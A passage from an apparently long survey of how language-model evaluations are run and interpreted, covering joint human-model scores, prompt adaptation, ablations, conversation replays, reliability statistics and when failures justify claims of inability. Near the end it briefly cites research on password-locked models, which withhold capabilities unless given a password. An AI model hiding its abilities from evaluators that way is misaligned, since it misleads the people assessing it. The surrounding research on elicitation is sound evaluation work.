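| Elementary maths | 43 | 88 | 81 | 86 |
| High-school maths | 30 | 64 | 45 | 62 |
| College maths | 30 | 41 | 40 | 46 |
| Physics | 57 | 62 | 46 | 67 |
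| Moral scenarios | 31 | 49 | 79 | 72 |

The letter-only scores were a poor guide to how well people did with the models. They were off by an average of 21 percentage points, compared with 10 for the free-text scores. Whether the scores were too high or too low also depended on the model. People using GPT-4o did worse in mathematics and physics than the model alone, though much better than they did without it. People using Llama roughly matched the model alone in mathematics and did far better than it on the moral scenarios, where they needed little help.

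The two models' free-text scores differed by 25 points. Among people who used the models, the gap was 9 points, or 5 if participants had first tried each question by themselves. Free-text scores predicted results on individual questions even less well, with a correlation of about 0.45 between the free-text score on a question and the joint score. Chang and colleagues calculate that the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if the two scores reflected the same underlying accuracy, even allowing for the small number of people who answered each question.

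GPT-4o alone got some questions right in all 50 attempts, but some people using it still got them wrong. In the conversations where this happened, the model gave the right answer only 36% of the time, a wrong answer 21% of the time and no clear answer 43% of the time. Often the participant had asked a related but different question, for example by leaving out a number that a maths problem depended on.

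Most of these failures therefore happened before the model had given the right answer. In the medical study, by contrast, the averages imply that the model had named a relevant condition in at least half of the failed cases. This may be because a maths reply usually contains one answer, which the user can copy, while a reply about symptoms contains several possibilities from which the user must choose.

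Some of the loss in ChatBench occurred because participants couldn't copy and paste, so they had to retype or paraphrase each problem. ChatBench disabled pasting to imitate someone with a question in mind, who would have no text to paste. The joint scores are a reasonable guide to how people do with their own questions, but they probably underestimate how a student would do with a homework problem on the screen. The free-text score, which comes from pasting in the whole question, is a better estimate for that student.

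People using the model also correctly answered some questions that it nearly always got wrong alone. In almost half of those successful conversations, the model had supplied the right answer, so the person's way of asking seems to have helped. When participants first answered a question by themselves and then used the chatbot, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

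### Predicting the joint score with a trained simulator

Chang and colleagues then trained GPT-4o to simulate their participants, using the real conversations about 237 of the questions. They had it hold new conversations about the other 159 and compared its accuracy on each question with real people's.

| Method of prediction | Correlation, people using GPT-4o | Correlation, people using Llama |
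|---|---|---|
| Model alone, letter | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Model alone, free text | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulator before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulator after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before training, the simulator made too few of the mistakes people make, and its predictions were worse than those made with no simulated user. Training made it the best predictor for both models, but for Llama it was only slightly better than the free-text test, which is far simpler to run. Its predictions for single questions were still off by 15 to 17 points on average. Part of that error is noise in the human scores, since some questions had as few as five answers. The simulator had learned from people answering the same kinds of question under the same rules, so these results don't show how well it would predict scores on a different task.

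### Separate estimates for the user and the model

A joint score doesn't separate the person's contribution from the model's. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) estimates both from ChatBench data on 667 people, using item response theory, a method psychologists developed for exams in which different people answer different questions. In this method, the chance of a correct answer depends on the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. The chance is 50% when the two are equal and about 73% when ability is one unit higher.

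In Riedl and Weidmann's version, each person has one ability for working alone and another for working with a model. Let $i$ be the person, $j$ the question and $m$ the model, and let $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ be the curve that turns the difference into a probability. Then

$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \begin{cases} \sigma(\theta_i - \beta_j) & \text{alone,} \\[4pt] \sigma\big((\kappa_i + \kappa_m) - (\beta_j + \gamma_j)\big) & \text{using model } m. \end{cases}$$

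Here $\theta_i$ is the person's ability alone, $\kappa_i$ is the person's ability when using a model, and $\kappa_m$ is what the model adds. The question's difficulty is $\beta_j$ for people working alone and changes by $\gamma_j$ when they have a model. The researchers can estimate these terms because people answered the same pool of questions with and without help and were randomly assigned a model. But each person used only one model, so the researchers can't tell whether someone works unusually well with GPT-4o in particular.

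By these estimates, GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama raised it by 16. The correlation between people's ability without a model and their ability with one was 0.34, based on only three questions answered alone per person. Among people who had answered six alone, it was 0.64. Ability alone would account for about 12% of the variation in ability with a model on the first figure, which suggests largely different skills, and 41% on the second. Both figures leave room for a separate skill, but its size is uncertain.

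Riedl and Weidmann suggest that part of this skill is working out what the model knows and what it needs to be told. A language model rated participants' messages for signs of this, and people with higher ratings did better with a chatbot. The evidence that they did no better alone is weaker, because the estimated link between ratings and performance alone was positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The rating scale also counted greetings and thanks as signs of the skill. Because the ratings were based on the messages, a well-written message could get a high rating and a good reply even if the writer hadn't thought about the model at all.

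### Did the pairs beat the model?

Riedl and Weidmann also conclude that people using GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. As in the triage dispute, this conclusion depends on the answer format. They give scores of 71% for GPT-4o and 39% for Llama, which match ChatBench's results when the models could answer only with a letter. The free-text scores are about 87% and 64%, averaging the subjects in the table weighted by their number of questions. People using GPT-4o scored about 78%, which is above the model's letter-only score but below its free-text score. Free text is closer to what the participants saw.

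With Llama, the pairs still score higher, at about 69% against 64%. Nearly all of that lead comes from the moral scenarios, where people scored higher without the model. This counts as synergy under Riedl and Weidmann's definition, which includes knowing when to trust one's own answer, but it is weak evidence that person and model worked out anything together that neither could have alone.

The same problem affects their finding that people improved even on questions the model "could not solve". They classified those questions by the letter-only test, but GPT-4o could probably have solved many of them in free text. A further analysis using the free-text scores is more convincing. On questions that the person and the model would each probably have got wrong alone, the pairs scored 4.6 points higher than if they had always taken the answer of whichever was more likely to be right. The 95% interval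 runs from 0.9 to 8.1 points, so the benefit seems real but could be very small.

Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed a 2021 experiment in which an AI system showed people its answer and an explanation but could not converse. On questions from a law school admission test, people alone scored 58.2%, the system scored 65.0% and people with its advice scored 69.3%. The advice raised people's scores by 24.7 points when the system was right and lowered them by 14.2 points when it was wrong. If those two effects stayed the same, advice from a system that was right less than about 37% of the time would make people worse. The joint score therefore depends as much on how often this system happened to be right as on how well people used it.

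### A better model or better prompts

People also change how they write prompts when they get a better model. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of this change using two image generators, DALL-E 2 and its successor DALL-E 3. In December 2023, 1,893 participants each made at least ten attempts to recreate a target picture by describing it, without knowing which generator they had. A program scored how closely each image resembled the target.

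People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, which was about a fifth of a standard deviation. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer. To separate the two changes, the researchers ran the prompts written for each generator on the other one as well. Write $Q(g, p)$ for the average similarity when generator $g$ receives prompts that people wrote while using generator $p$. The total gain then splits into two parts:

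$$Q(3,3) - Q(2,2) = \underbrace{Q(3,2) - Q(2,2)}_{\text{model effect}} + \underbrace{Q(3,3) - Q(3,2)}_{\text{prompting effect}}.$$

The model effect was 0.0084 (51% of the gain) and the prompting effect was 0.0079 (48%). The figures don't add up because of rounding. Jahani and colleagues conclude that about half of the improvement came from people adapting their prompts.

The split between prompting and the generator depends on which is changed first. The paper's formula changes the generator first and the prompts second. When the prompts are changed first, running the DALL-E 3 prompts on DALL-E 2 gains only 0.0020, which could easily be chance. In that order, prompting accounts for about 12% of the improvement and the generator for 88%. Neither order is more correct, so it is fairer to say that about 51% of the gain came from the new generator with old prompts, 12% from new prompts with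 the old generator, and 37% appeared only when both changed.

An evaluator who reuses old prompts on a new model measures $Q(3,2)$, and in this experiment would have seen only half of the improvement that users got.

Automatic rewriting was not a substitute for people adapting their prompts. In a third group, GPT-4 rewrote each prompt before DALL-E 3 received it, which cut the newer generator's benefit by 58%. GPT-4 often added details or changed the meaning, a serious fault when the aim is to copy a particular picture. Rewriting did help in sharded conversations, where the rewriter only had to gather facts the user had already given.

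The design works for image generators because each prompt in this experiment stood alone. In a conversation, the user's second message depends on the model's first reply, so a researcher can't send old messages to a new model and treat the result as a real exchange.

### Telling people that a model is better or worse than it is

Users' expectations could also affect a joint score. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, July 2026) reported an experiment in which 162 people each used one of six GPT or Claude models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. An introductory page described the model accurately to a third of them and described a stronger or weaker model from the same family to the rest, so someone using GPT-3.5 might believe it was GPT-5.

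Participants then worked with the model on three tasks: recreating a picture, writing a message applying for a sales job, and inventing funny phrases to fit sets of initials. Before starting, those who expected a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those who expected a weaker one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed as they used the model but did not disappear.

Expectations also changed how people worked, most clearly on the last task. People who thought they had a stronger model sent more messages, wrote shorter ones and mostly gave orders. Those who thought they had a weaker model wrote longer messages, collaborated more and relied less on the model's wording.

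Using a model one level stronger, for example GPT-5 instead of GPT-4, raised the quality of the finished work by 0.44 standard deviations. Describing the model as one level stronger raised it by 0.14, which could be chance. The published figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.4 for the effect of the description, so it could be almost as large as the effect of a better model. The scores were also noisy. GPT-5 graded the work, and its scores correlated weakly with those of human graders, at about 0.3, although the human graders agreed with one another no better.

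Whether the model had met participants' expectations strongly predicted how their opinion of it changed in the ratings they gave afterwards, but how well they had done on the tasks did not. A user's verdict that a model "couldn't do it" may therefore reflect the user's expectations more than the work they produced together.

### Skill and experience

People who are weak at a task tend to gain the most from a model but still score below it. On ChatBench's college mathematics questions, people alone got 28% right, people using GPT-4o got 52%, and GPT-4o alone, answering in free text, got 73%. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o would turn a wrong answer into a right one on 41% of questions for the least able third of participants and on 24% for the most able third.

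Weaker participants gained more because they had more wrong answers to fix, not because they used the model better. With the model's help, each group got right about 70% of the questions they would have got wrong alone, and got wrong about 15% of those they would have got right.

Experts using a model can also do worse than the model alone. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors using a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. In another study, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with an AI system's help than without it, and the system alone again did best. An expert may be better at spotting a model's mistakes, but can also overrule it when it is right.

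There is less evidence on the effect of experience with chatbots than on the effect of knowledge of the subject. Morabito and colleagues found that the description of the model swayed the opinions of frequent chatbot users as much as those of people who seldom used chatbots, but this result does not cover the accuracy of their work. In the image experiment, participants with no special training adapted to a new generator within a single session of about 22 minutes, so a test of first-time users may partly measure how much they have learned about using the model.

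## Experimental designs that separate the causes of failure

The performance gap between a model working alone and people using it can have several causes at once. Researchers can measure one cause with an ablation, which removes or replaces a single part of the test and keeps everything else the same, though changing only one thing is hard in practice.

### Removing the user

Barres and colleagues removed the user from τ²-bench's telecom tasks, in which a simulated customer has a phone that doesn't work properly. In Default mode, the agent can view and change the customer's account, for example by enabling roaming, but only the customer can operate the phone. If airplane mode is on, the agent has to get the customer to notice this and turn it off.

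No-User mode is meant to test the agent's reasoning without a conversation, so there is no customer. The agent receives a ticket that summarises the problem and states what would count as solving it, and it operates the phone itself. Oracle Plan mode is meant to test how well the agent works with a customer when it already knows what to do. The agent receives the full sequence of actions that solves the problem, including those the customer must take.

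Each agent attempted 114 tasks four times. In Default mode, GPT-4.1 succeeded 34% of the time and o4-mini 42%. Their scores were 18 and 25 points higher in No-User mode, where there was no customer, which implies success rates of about 52% and 67%. Barres and colleagues attribute the gap to having to communicate and coordinate with a user.

But adding the simulated customer back also takes away the agent's ticket, which summarizes the problem and defines success. In Default mode, the agent may be told only "I cannot use mobile data" and has to find out the rest, so it could do worse even if it guided customers perfectly. When the agent controls the phone directly, it also avoids the simulated customer's mistakes.

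Laid out as a grid, the comparison has two empty cells:

| | Customer operates the phone | Agent operates the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Agent learns about the problem from the customer | Default | Missing |
| Agent receives the ticket | Missing | No-User |

The more useful missing arm is the one where the agent receives the ticket but still has to work through the customer. If GPT-4.1 scored 45% there, the ticket would account for 11 of the 18 points, and having to act through the customer would account for the other 7. The other missing arm, where the customer describes the problem and then hands over the phone, would show whether the ticket adds as many points when the agent can investigate for itself.

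The existing modes do show that coordination wasn't the only difficulty. On short tasks, No-User scores were 30 to 40 points higher than Default scores, but the gap shrank to less than 20 points as the number of required actions grew. Default scores were close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions, so the models must have failed most of those tasks even when they had a ticket and no customer.

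Oracle Plan mode raised both models' scores, and raised o4-mini's more than GPT-4.1's. However, Oracle Plan scores fell when the researchers also gave the agents a more detailed guide to solving each type of problem. Barres and colleagues suspect that the guide confused agents that already had the answer. Since extra help can lower scores, the difference between two modes doesn't always measure only the difficulty that the help removed.

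These gaps are for models from early 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 98.0% on the telecom tasks with GPT-4.1 as the customer. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, an independent leaderboard, lists JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 at 99.1%. Removing the customer could raise GPT-5.5's score by at most 2 points, so repeating the experiment with current models will require harder tasks.

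### Hiding one fact

A cleaner ablation changes a single fact. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, gave a model 40 tasks in which three teams change a shared setting, undo the change and apply it again. The model had to work out which version of the setting was in force. It got all 40 right when it could see the last event. With that event hidden, three histories produced the same log, and the model got between 12 and 17 right, which is about chance. Longer reasoning, reviewers and majority votes did not help significantly. When Heng added one sentence stating the missing event, the model got all 40 right.

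Heng also gives an exact condition for when missing information makes reliable success impossible. Let $y$ be what the model can see, $\Omega^{-1}(y)$ the set of situations that would look like $y$, and $C(x)$ the set of acceptable replies in situation $x$. A model can always reply acceptably exactly when, for every $y$,

$$\bigcap_{x \in \Omega^{-1}(y)} C(x) \neq \emptyset.$$

At least one reply must be acceptable in all the situations that fit what the model can see. The rice question fails this condition if the scorer accepts only a number, because four diners need 300 grams and six need 450. If the scorer also accepts "How many people are coming?", the condition holds, because that reply suits both situations. The protocol therefore helps determine whether a task is possible.

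This design works when the researcher knows exactly which fact decides the answer, but it helps less with a long conversation in which the model had every fact and still failed.

### Replaying a conversation with edits

GPT-4o did worse in sharded conversations even when the user restated everything at the end, so its own earlier replies were an obvious possible cause. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by editing those replies.

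They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and the much smaller Qwen3-14B, on the original sharded tasks and saved the conversations. They then kept the user's messages, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the final answer again.

Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by 0.027 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.041), from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. The five models had lost about 0.19 on average when the tasks came in pieces, so neutralising their earlier replies recovered only about a seventh of the loss.

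The small average combines large effects in both directions. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that involved calling software tools and fell by 0.133 on code, perhaps because an early draft of a program is often worth keeping. On tasks that the model either passes or fails, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into passes, but it also turned 195 of 1,329 passes into failures. These results show that a model's earlier replies can affect its final answer, but deleting them all is a poor remedy.

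Replacing long replies with one word also shortens the conversation, which might raise scores by itself. To test this, Li and colleagues took a sample of 264 conversations and repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. Scores rose by 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the single word, so the shorter conversation doesn't seem to explain the gain.

To find out which replies mattered, they then edited one reply at a time, keeping the conversation before it the same and having the model rewrite everything after it. They did this for 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than with the complete request. In 151 of them (63.7%), replacing at least one reply raised the final score.

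It would be a mistake to conclude that a single bad reply caused 63.7% of the failures. The researchers had selected conversations that went badly, and each conversation got about six chances to improve, one for each reply they edited. Suppose that rerunning part of a failed conversation, with no edit at all, improves the score 10% of the time. Six independent reruns would then produce at least one improvement in

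$$1 - 0.9^6 \approx 47\%$$

of conversations. Chance does affect these replays, even at a temperature of zero. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of the edits with the largest effects twice more, only 43 gave the same kind of result (better, worse or unchanged) all three times.

An unedited replay controls for this. Researchers leave the original reply in place, have the model rewrite everything after it, and compare the result with the edited version. Li and colleagues did this for 219 edits in 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B. The edited versions scored 0.085 higher on average (interval 0.027 to 0.154). They did better than the unedited replays in 57 cases, worse in 35 and equally well in 127. So some of the original replies did harm, at least with this model. The 63.7% figure lacks this control because it comes from comparing edited replays only with the original results. Some of the 151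 conversations would probably have improved without the edit.

All these replays also keep the user's later messages unchanged. Suppose the model originally asked "How many snowballs can Jay make in an hour?" and the user answered "20". If the edit replaces the model's question with "Acknowledged", the user's next message is still "20", although a real user who hadn't been asked the question would have written something else.

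Li and colleagues deliberately exclude such reactions. If the user could respond to the edit, a better final answer might come from the user's new message rather than from removing the old reply. With the user's messages fixed, any difference beyond chance comes from the model's own words. But the experiment can't predict how the conversation would have gone if the model had replied differently. For that, a researcher would have to restart the simulated user from the edited turn, many times with the edit and many times without it, and accept some errors from the simulator.

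### Crossing models with users, wordings and protocols

An effect that appears with one model may not appear with another. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent throughout so they could attribute differences in success to the users. They acknowledge that this can't show whether a stronger or weaker agent would respond differently to the same users. To find out, a researcher has to test every model with every user, which statisticians call a crossed design.

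Suppose model A completes 70% of tasks with a patient user and 50% with a curt one, while model B completes 60% with each. The four scores have a variance of 50, none of which comes from a general difference between the models, because both average 60%. Half comes from the users, because scores average 65% with the patient user and 55% with the curt one. The other half comes from an interaction between model and user, because changing the user changes A's score but not B's. Testing with only one kind of user would be misleading, because A scores higher with the patient user and B with the curt one.

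A full version would also cross wordings and protocols. Five models, four users, three wordings and two protocols make 120 combinations. Running each combination three times on each of 50 tasks would take 18,000 conversations. A τ²-bench conversation with GPT-4.1 on both sides cost 14.5 cents, and at that price the full set would cost about $2,600.

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book, provides the statistics for such designs. It splits the variation in scores by source and estimates how far a result would hold under other conditions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 22 agent benchmarks. The paper's main dataset contains 29,923 runs on nine of these benchmarks and covers various combinations of models, tasks and scaffolds, but it does not treat users or wordings as separate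 factors.

For a ranking of models, they calculate reliability as

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{MT}^2}{n_T} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MS}^2}{n_S} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_T n_S}}.$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance due to lasting differences between models. The terms $\sigma_{MT}^2$ and $\sigma_{MS}^2$ measure how much models' relative performance changes with the task and with the scaffold, $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining variance, and $n_T$ and $n_S$ are the numbers of tasks and scaffolds. A result near 1 means the ranking should hold with other tasks and scaffolds of the same kind. The formula leaves out the effect of a scaffold that helps every model equally, because that effect doesn't change the ranking.

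Adding tasks shrinks only the terms that contain $n_T$. If $\sigma_M^2$ and $\sigma_{MS}^2$ are equal and the test uses one scaffold, reliability can't exceed 0.5 however many tasks it has. With two scaffolds, the ceiling is 0.67. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.10 on the nine benchmarks. For Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

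Reliability also depended heavily on what was being ranked. Rankings of complete systems, each a particular model in a particular scaffold, had reliabilities between 0.935 and 0.994, while rankings of the underlying models had reliabilities between 0.148 and 0.841. A buyer can therefore trust a leaderboard to compare complete systems even when it is weak evidence about which model is better in general.

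The same reasoning applies to users if $S$ stands for simulated users instead of scaffolds. A benchmark with thousands of tasks and one simulated customer can measure precisely how models do with that customer without showing whether their ranking would hold with another. In *MIMESIS* (2026), agents trained in three ways kept the same ranking with all nine simulated users tested. The agents were related versions from one project, though, and unrelated models might be less consistent.

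Scaffolds had a larger effect in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), which tested three models with each of four scaffolds and kept the simulated user the same. GPT-4o's success rate on 15 τ-bench retail tasks ranged from 40.0% to 66.7% depending on the scaffold. Each task was run once, so the difference is only four tasks and may be partly due to chance.

Small designs also give imprecise estimates of reliability. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used four scaffolds and four benchmarks and estimated reliability at 0.251, with an interval from 0 to 0.879, so the ranking could be anywhere from almost worthless to very good.

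*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires different versions of a prompt to keep the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. Otherwise, some of the variance that researchers attribute to wording will come from differences in what they asked for. Researchers also need to run each version more than once. *Brittlebench* ran each version of a question only once, so its estimate of the effect of wording includes some run-to-run noise and is an upper bound.

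*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on the method, separates variation that changes the order of scores from variation that moves them all up or down together. The second kind leaves a ranking intact but matters to a regulator who requires a score of at least 80%.

Splitting the variance explains why scores differ, but not necessarily why models fail. If a broken answer key makes every model fail the same third of the tasks in every condition, those failures create no differences between models, users or protocols, and the tasks only appear hard in the analysis.

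A scoring fault that affects models unequally is worse, because its effects will look like differences between the models. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes one. To work out the correct final database, τ-bench's scoring function carries out the reference solution in the agent's database and leaves the result there. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own score, because the function records the agent's result first. But Chen's software ran a separate check after each conversation, and often checked the reference solution's result instead of the agent's. Correcting this over 4,320 conversations lowered the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. Each agent's rate fell by between 24 and 34 points, and a different agent ranked first.

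### Coding transcripts for types of failure

Researchers can also read the transcripts and label what went wrong. This takes fewer resources than running new conversations, and it works on conversations with real users that nobody can repeat. *PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026) used this method on 400 conversations between pairs of GPT-4o agents. Each pair had to solve a puzzle in which neither agent had everything it needed. In one puzzle, agent A sees a row of four abstract shapes and describes them to agent B, who has to reproduce the row. In another, A sees a map and B moves through it without one. The pairs solved 60.5% of the puzzles.

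GPT-4o then listed the errors in every transcript, successful or not, and described each one in general terms. Software grouped the 1,621 descriptions by similar meaning, which produced six types of failure: misreading an image, reasoning poorly about space, losing track of progress, not using feedback, not verifying the state of the task, and communicating unclearly.

Failure to use feedback stood out among the error types. It occurred in 78.5% of the unsuccessful conversations and 21.5% of the successful ones, which works out to a failure rate of about 70% for conversations with this error and about 15% for those without it. In one transcript, B submitted four shapes, learned that two were wrong, tried another combination and then submitted the original four again.

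Ignoring feedback may not have caused the failures. Nearly two-thirds of these errors came from puzzles with abstract shapes, which were also the hardest type, with a success rate of 34%. The shapes may be difficult to describe, which would produce both more errors and more failures. Hernandez and Wilson adjusted for puzzle type and the other error types, and ignoring feedback was still the error most strongly associated with failure. However, this adjustment doesn't account for differences in difficulty between puzzles of the same type.

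Another problem is that the adjustment did not include conversation length. Pairs that solved the grid puzzle typically needed four turns, while unsuccessful pairs could continue for up to 30. A pair that is failing for any reason therefore gets more negative feedback and more chances to ignore it. GPT-4o also read whole conversations, so a bad ending may have made it more likely to find mistakes.

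A simple comparison could make it look as if failing to verify helps, because verification errors appeared in 89.3% of successful conversations and only 70.3% of unsuccessful ones. Hernandez and Wilson suggest that successful pairs were more active and so had more opportunities to make these errors. After their adjustment, verification errors were associated with failure.

They also ran an experiment with 200 further conversations, in which both agents received extra instructions aimed at all six types of failure, such as never to resubmit an answer after a failure. Success rose to 70.5%, and the increase is unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.019$). This is better evidence that the instructions helped, but all the instructions were added at once, and there was no comparison with a neutral prompt of the same length, so the gain can't be credited to better use of feedback in particular.

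Replays could test that more directly. A researcher could find the turn where B resubmits a rejected answer, replace it with a wrong answer that hasn't been tried, and let the conversation continue. If the edited replays succeeded more often than unedited replays from the same point, then repeating the answer did some harm. Transcript coding can help researchers choose which turns to edit.

### Dividing the credit between two fixes

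As with the image generators and their prompts, the improvement credited to each of two fixes can depend on which is applied first. Suppose a travel company tests a booking assistant on 100 requests. Each request has two versions, one in the customer's own words and one written out in full by staff after phoning the customer. The company tests the assistant on both versions, with and without allowing it to ask questions.

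| | No questions | Questions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's own wording | 50% | 80% |
| Full statement | 90% | 92% |

Together, the two fixes raise the score by 42 points, from 50% to 92%. If the company improves the wording first, the score rises to 90%, and allowing questions then adds 2 points. If it allows questions first, the score rises to 80%, and better wording then adds 12. Depending on the order, better wording therefore accounts for 40 or 12 points, and allowing questions for 2 or 30.

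The fixes overlap because both supply missing facts. If a customer forgets to mention the date of travel, it is enough for either the staff to add it or the assistant to ask for it. One fix alone gains 40 points and the other gains 30, but together they gain 42, which is 28 less than the sum.

One way to divide the credit is to average over the two orders:

$$\text{wording} = \tfrac{1}{2}(40 + 12) = 26, \qquad \text{repair} = \tfrac{1}{2}(2 + 30) = 16.$$

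These averages are called Shapley values, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who devised them to divide a group's winnings among its members. They always add up to the total gain, here 42 points, and don't depend on which fix is applied first. With more than two causes, the method averages over every order, so it needs a score for every combination of fixes, which means 16 conditions for four causes.

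Another solution is to choose in advance the order in which to assign variance to each factor, and to justify that order. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) splits the variance in scores on reasoning tests by assigning it first to the task and the method, then to the number of tokens the model used. Token use therefore accounts only for differences that the task and method don't already explain.

A practical decision should often rest on the gain for the inputs a product actually receives, rather than on the average. The company can't rewrite every customer's message, so it needs to know how much questions would help with the wording customers use, which is 30 points. A developer whose product always receives complete forms would gain only 2 points, which could easily be chance on 100 requests.

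The order doesn't affect the last 8 points. Even with a full statement and permission to ask, the assistant fails 8 requests, and only these failures may be due to inability. Someone who had seen only the first score might have thought the assistant was unable to handle 50 requests.

Some of the 8 may drop out too, because the scorer rejected a good booking or the assistant was unlucky on a single run. The company should check whether the assistant succeeded with any of these requests in another condition. If it completed three of them from the full statement when it couldn't ask questions, it may have failed this time because it asked something unnecessary and muddled the booking. Only five candidates would then remain.

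## When a failure justifies saying that a model cannot do a task

Suppose the travel company is left with five requests that its assistant failed in every condition. To conclude that the assistant can't handle them, the company would have to argue roughly as follows:

1. The assistant failed the requests.
2. The test supplied everything that a capable assistant would need.
3. The failures persisted when the company varied the wording, the answer format and the opportunities for repair.
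4. Therefore the assistant lacks the capability.

The conclusion could be false even if all three premises are true, because some untried wording might have worked. The premises only make inability more probable, and how much more depends on the evidence for each.

### Evidence for the premises

Some of the recorded failures may still come from bad luck or a scoring fault, so the company should run each request several times and have someone read the transcripts. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes such a check, in which some surprising failures turned out to be correct answers that the scoring code had rejected for containing spaces or line breaks.

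A reference solution shows that a task can be done, but the person who wrote it may have had a fact or a tool that the model lacked. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that an agent can also fail because it meets a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that blocks automated visitors) or a limit on its number of requests. In their evaluations, a person may step in when an obstacle is unrelated to the ability being tested. One agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store with a single avoidable intervention, after it lost track of where some credentials were. Testers have to record such help because the helper can easily end up doing part of the task.

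The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) suggests rerunning evaluations under different conditions and varying individual parts of the setup, such as the strength of the prompts. The variations should test different explanations for the failure. Ten paraphrases that all omit the travel date test only the wording. The company would learn more by having a second employee write out the request, accepting an answer in any form, and pointing out the assistant's first mistake before letting it continue.

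A new prompt must not supply the ability being tested. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of translating single words from French. Asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that contains a French–English dictionary does much of the translation for the model.

### Gwern's maxim

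In the 2020 essay *GPT-3*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence", where sampling means having a model generate text. A failure shows only that the particular prompt didn't work. In a post that July, preserved in the discussion thread *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), Gwern wrote that a better prompt or better settings had eventually fixed nearly every apparent failure of GPT-3.

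In one of the essay's examples, GPT-3 scored below chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, until better prompts raised its score above 70%. In another, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis searched for GPT-3's failures through AI Dungeon, a text game that used an altered version of the model. When Douglas Summers-Stay gave the failed questions to GPT-3 itself, it answered half of them correctly.

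The obvious objection to the maxim is that it makes claims of inability untestable, since nobody can try every prompt and a defender can always say that the right one hasn't been found. The maxim also makes success too easy if each question may have its own prompt. A model that guesses independently under each of ten prompts has a 99.9% chance of answering a given yes-or-no question correctly at least once. A claim of capability should therefore require, as Harding and Sharadin's definition does, one set of conditions that works reliably across many questions.

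Davis tested a prompt meant to stop GPT-3 from answering nonsense questions seriously, one of its best-known failures. The prompt told GPT-3 to reply "Yo be real" to nonsense, and Davis's version also let it say "I don't know". GPT-3 replied "Yo be real" to some meaningful questions and "I don't know" to many easy ones. The prompt had fixed the original error but caused new ones, so success on the nonsense questions alone would have been poor evidence that GPT-3 could tell sense from nonsense.

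Gwern treated inability as testable in practice. The essay lists four usual causes of failure: too little room for text, a poor prompt, the way GPT-3 splits words into pieces, and unlucky sampling. Gwern would consider the explanation that language models will never solve a problem only after ruling these out. GPT-3's failure on parity, the problem of telling whether a string of digits contains an odd or even number of ones, came close to meeting this standard. GPT-3 gave the two possible answers almost exactly equal probability, however many worked examples Gwern added. A model that partly grasped the problem would probably have leaned towards the right answer, so this result is better evidence of inability than a wrong answer alone.

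The maxim is correct that a failure does not prove that a model cannot do a task. But a failure can still be strong evidence of this, and people who decide whether to use or release a model rarely have proof.

### How far a failure changes the odds

Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model can or can't do a task. The first test is a poor one that leaves out a detail. Capable models fail it 45% of the time, and incapable ones fail it 98% of the time, because they occasionally guess right. If the model fails, the chance that it is capable is

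$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.45}{0.5 \times 0.45 + 0.5 \times 0.98} \approx 31\%.$$

A 45% failure rate is realistic. Models in Intent-Eval failed about that often when they received the details over several turns, although they could solve most of the tasks.

Now the tester gives the model a fully specified test, which capable models fail only 5% of the time and incapable ones still fail 98% of the time. The two tests are independent, in the sense that a capable model's failure on one doesn't make its failure on the other any more likely, and the same goes for an incapable model. After a second failure, the odds that the model is capable are

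$$\frac{0.45}{0.98} \times \frac{0.05}{0.98} \approx 0.023,$$

or a chance of about 2%. The better test does most of the work. A failure on that test alone would have cut the chance from 50% to about 5%.

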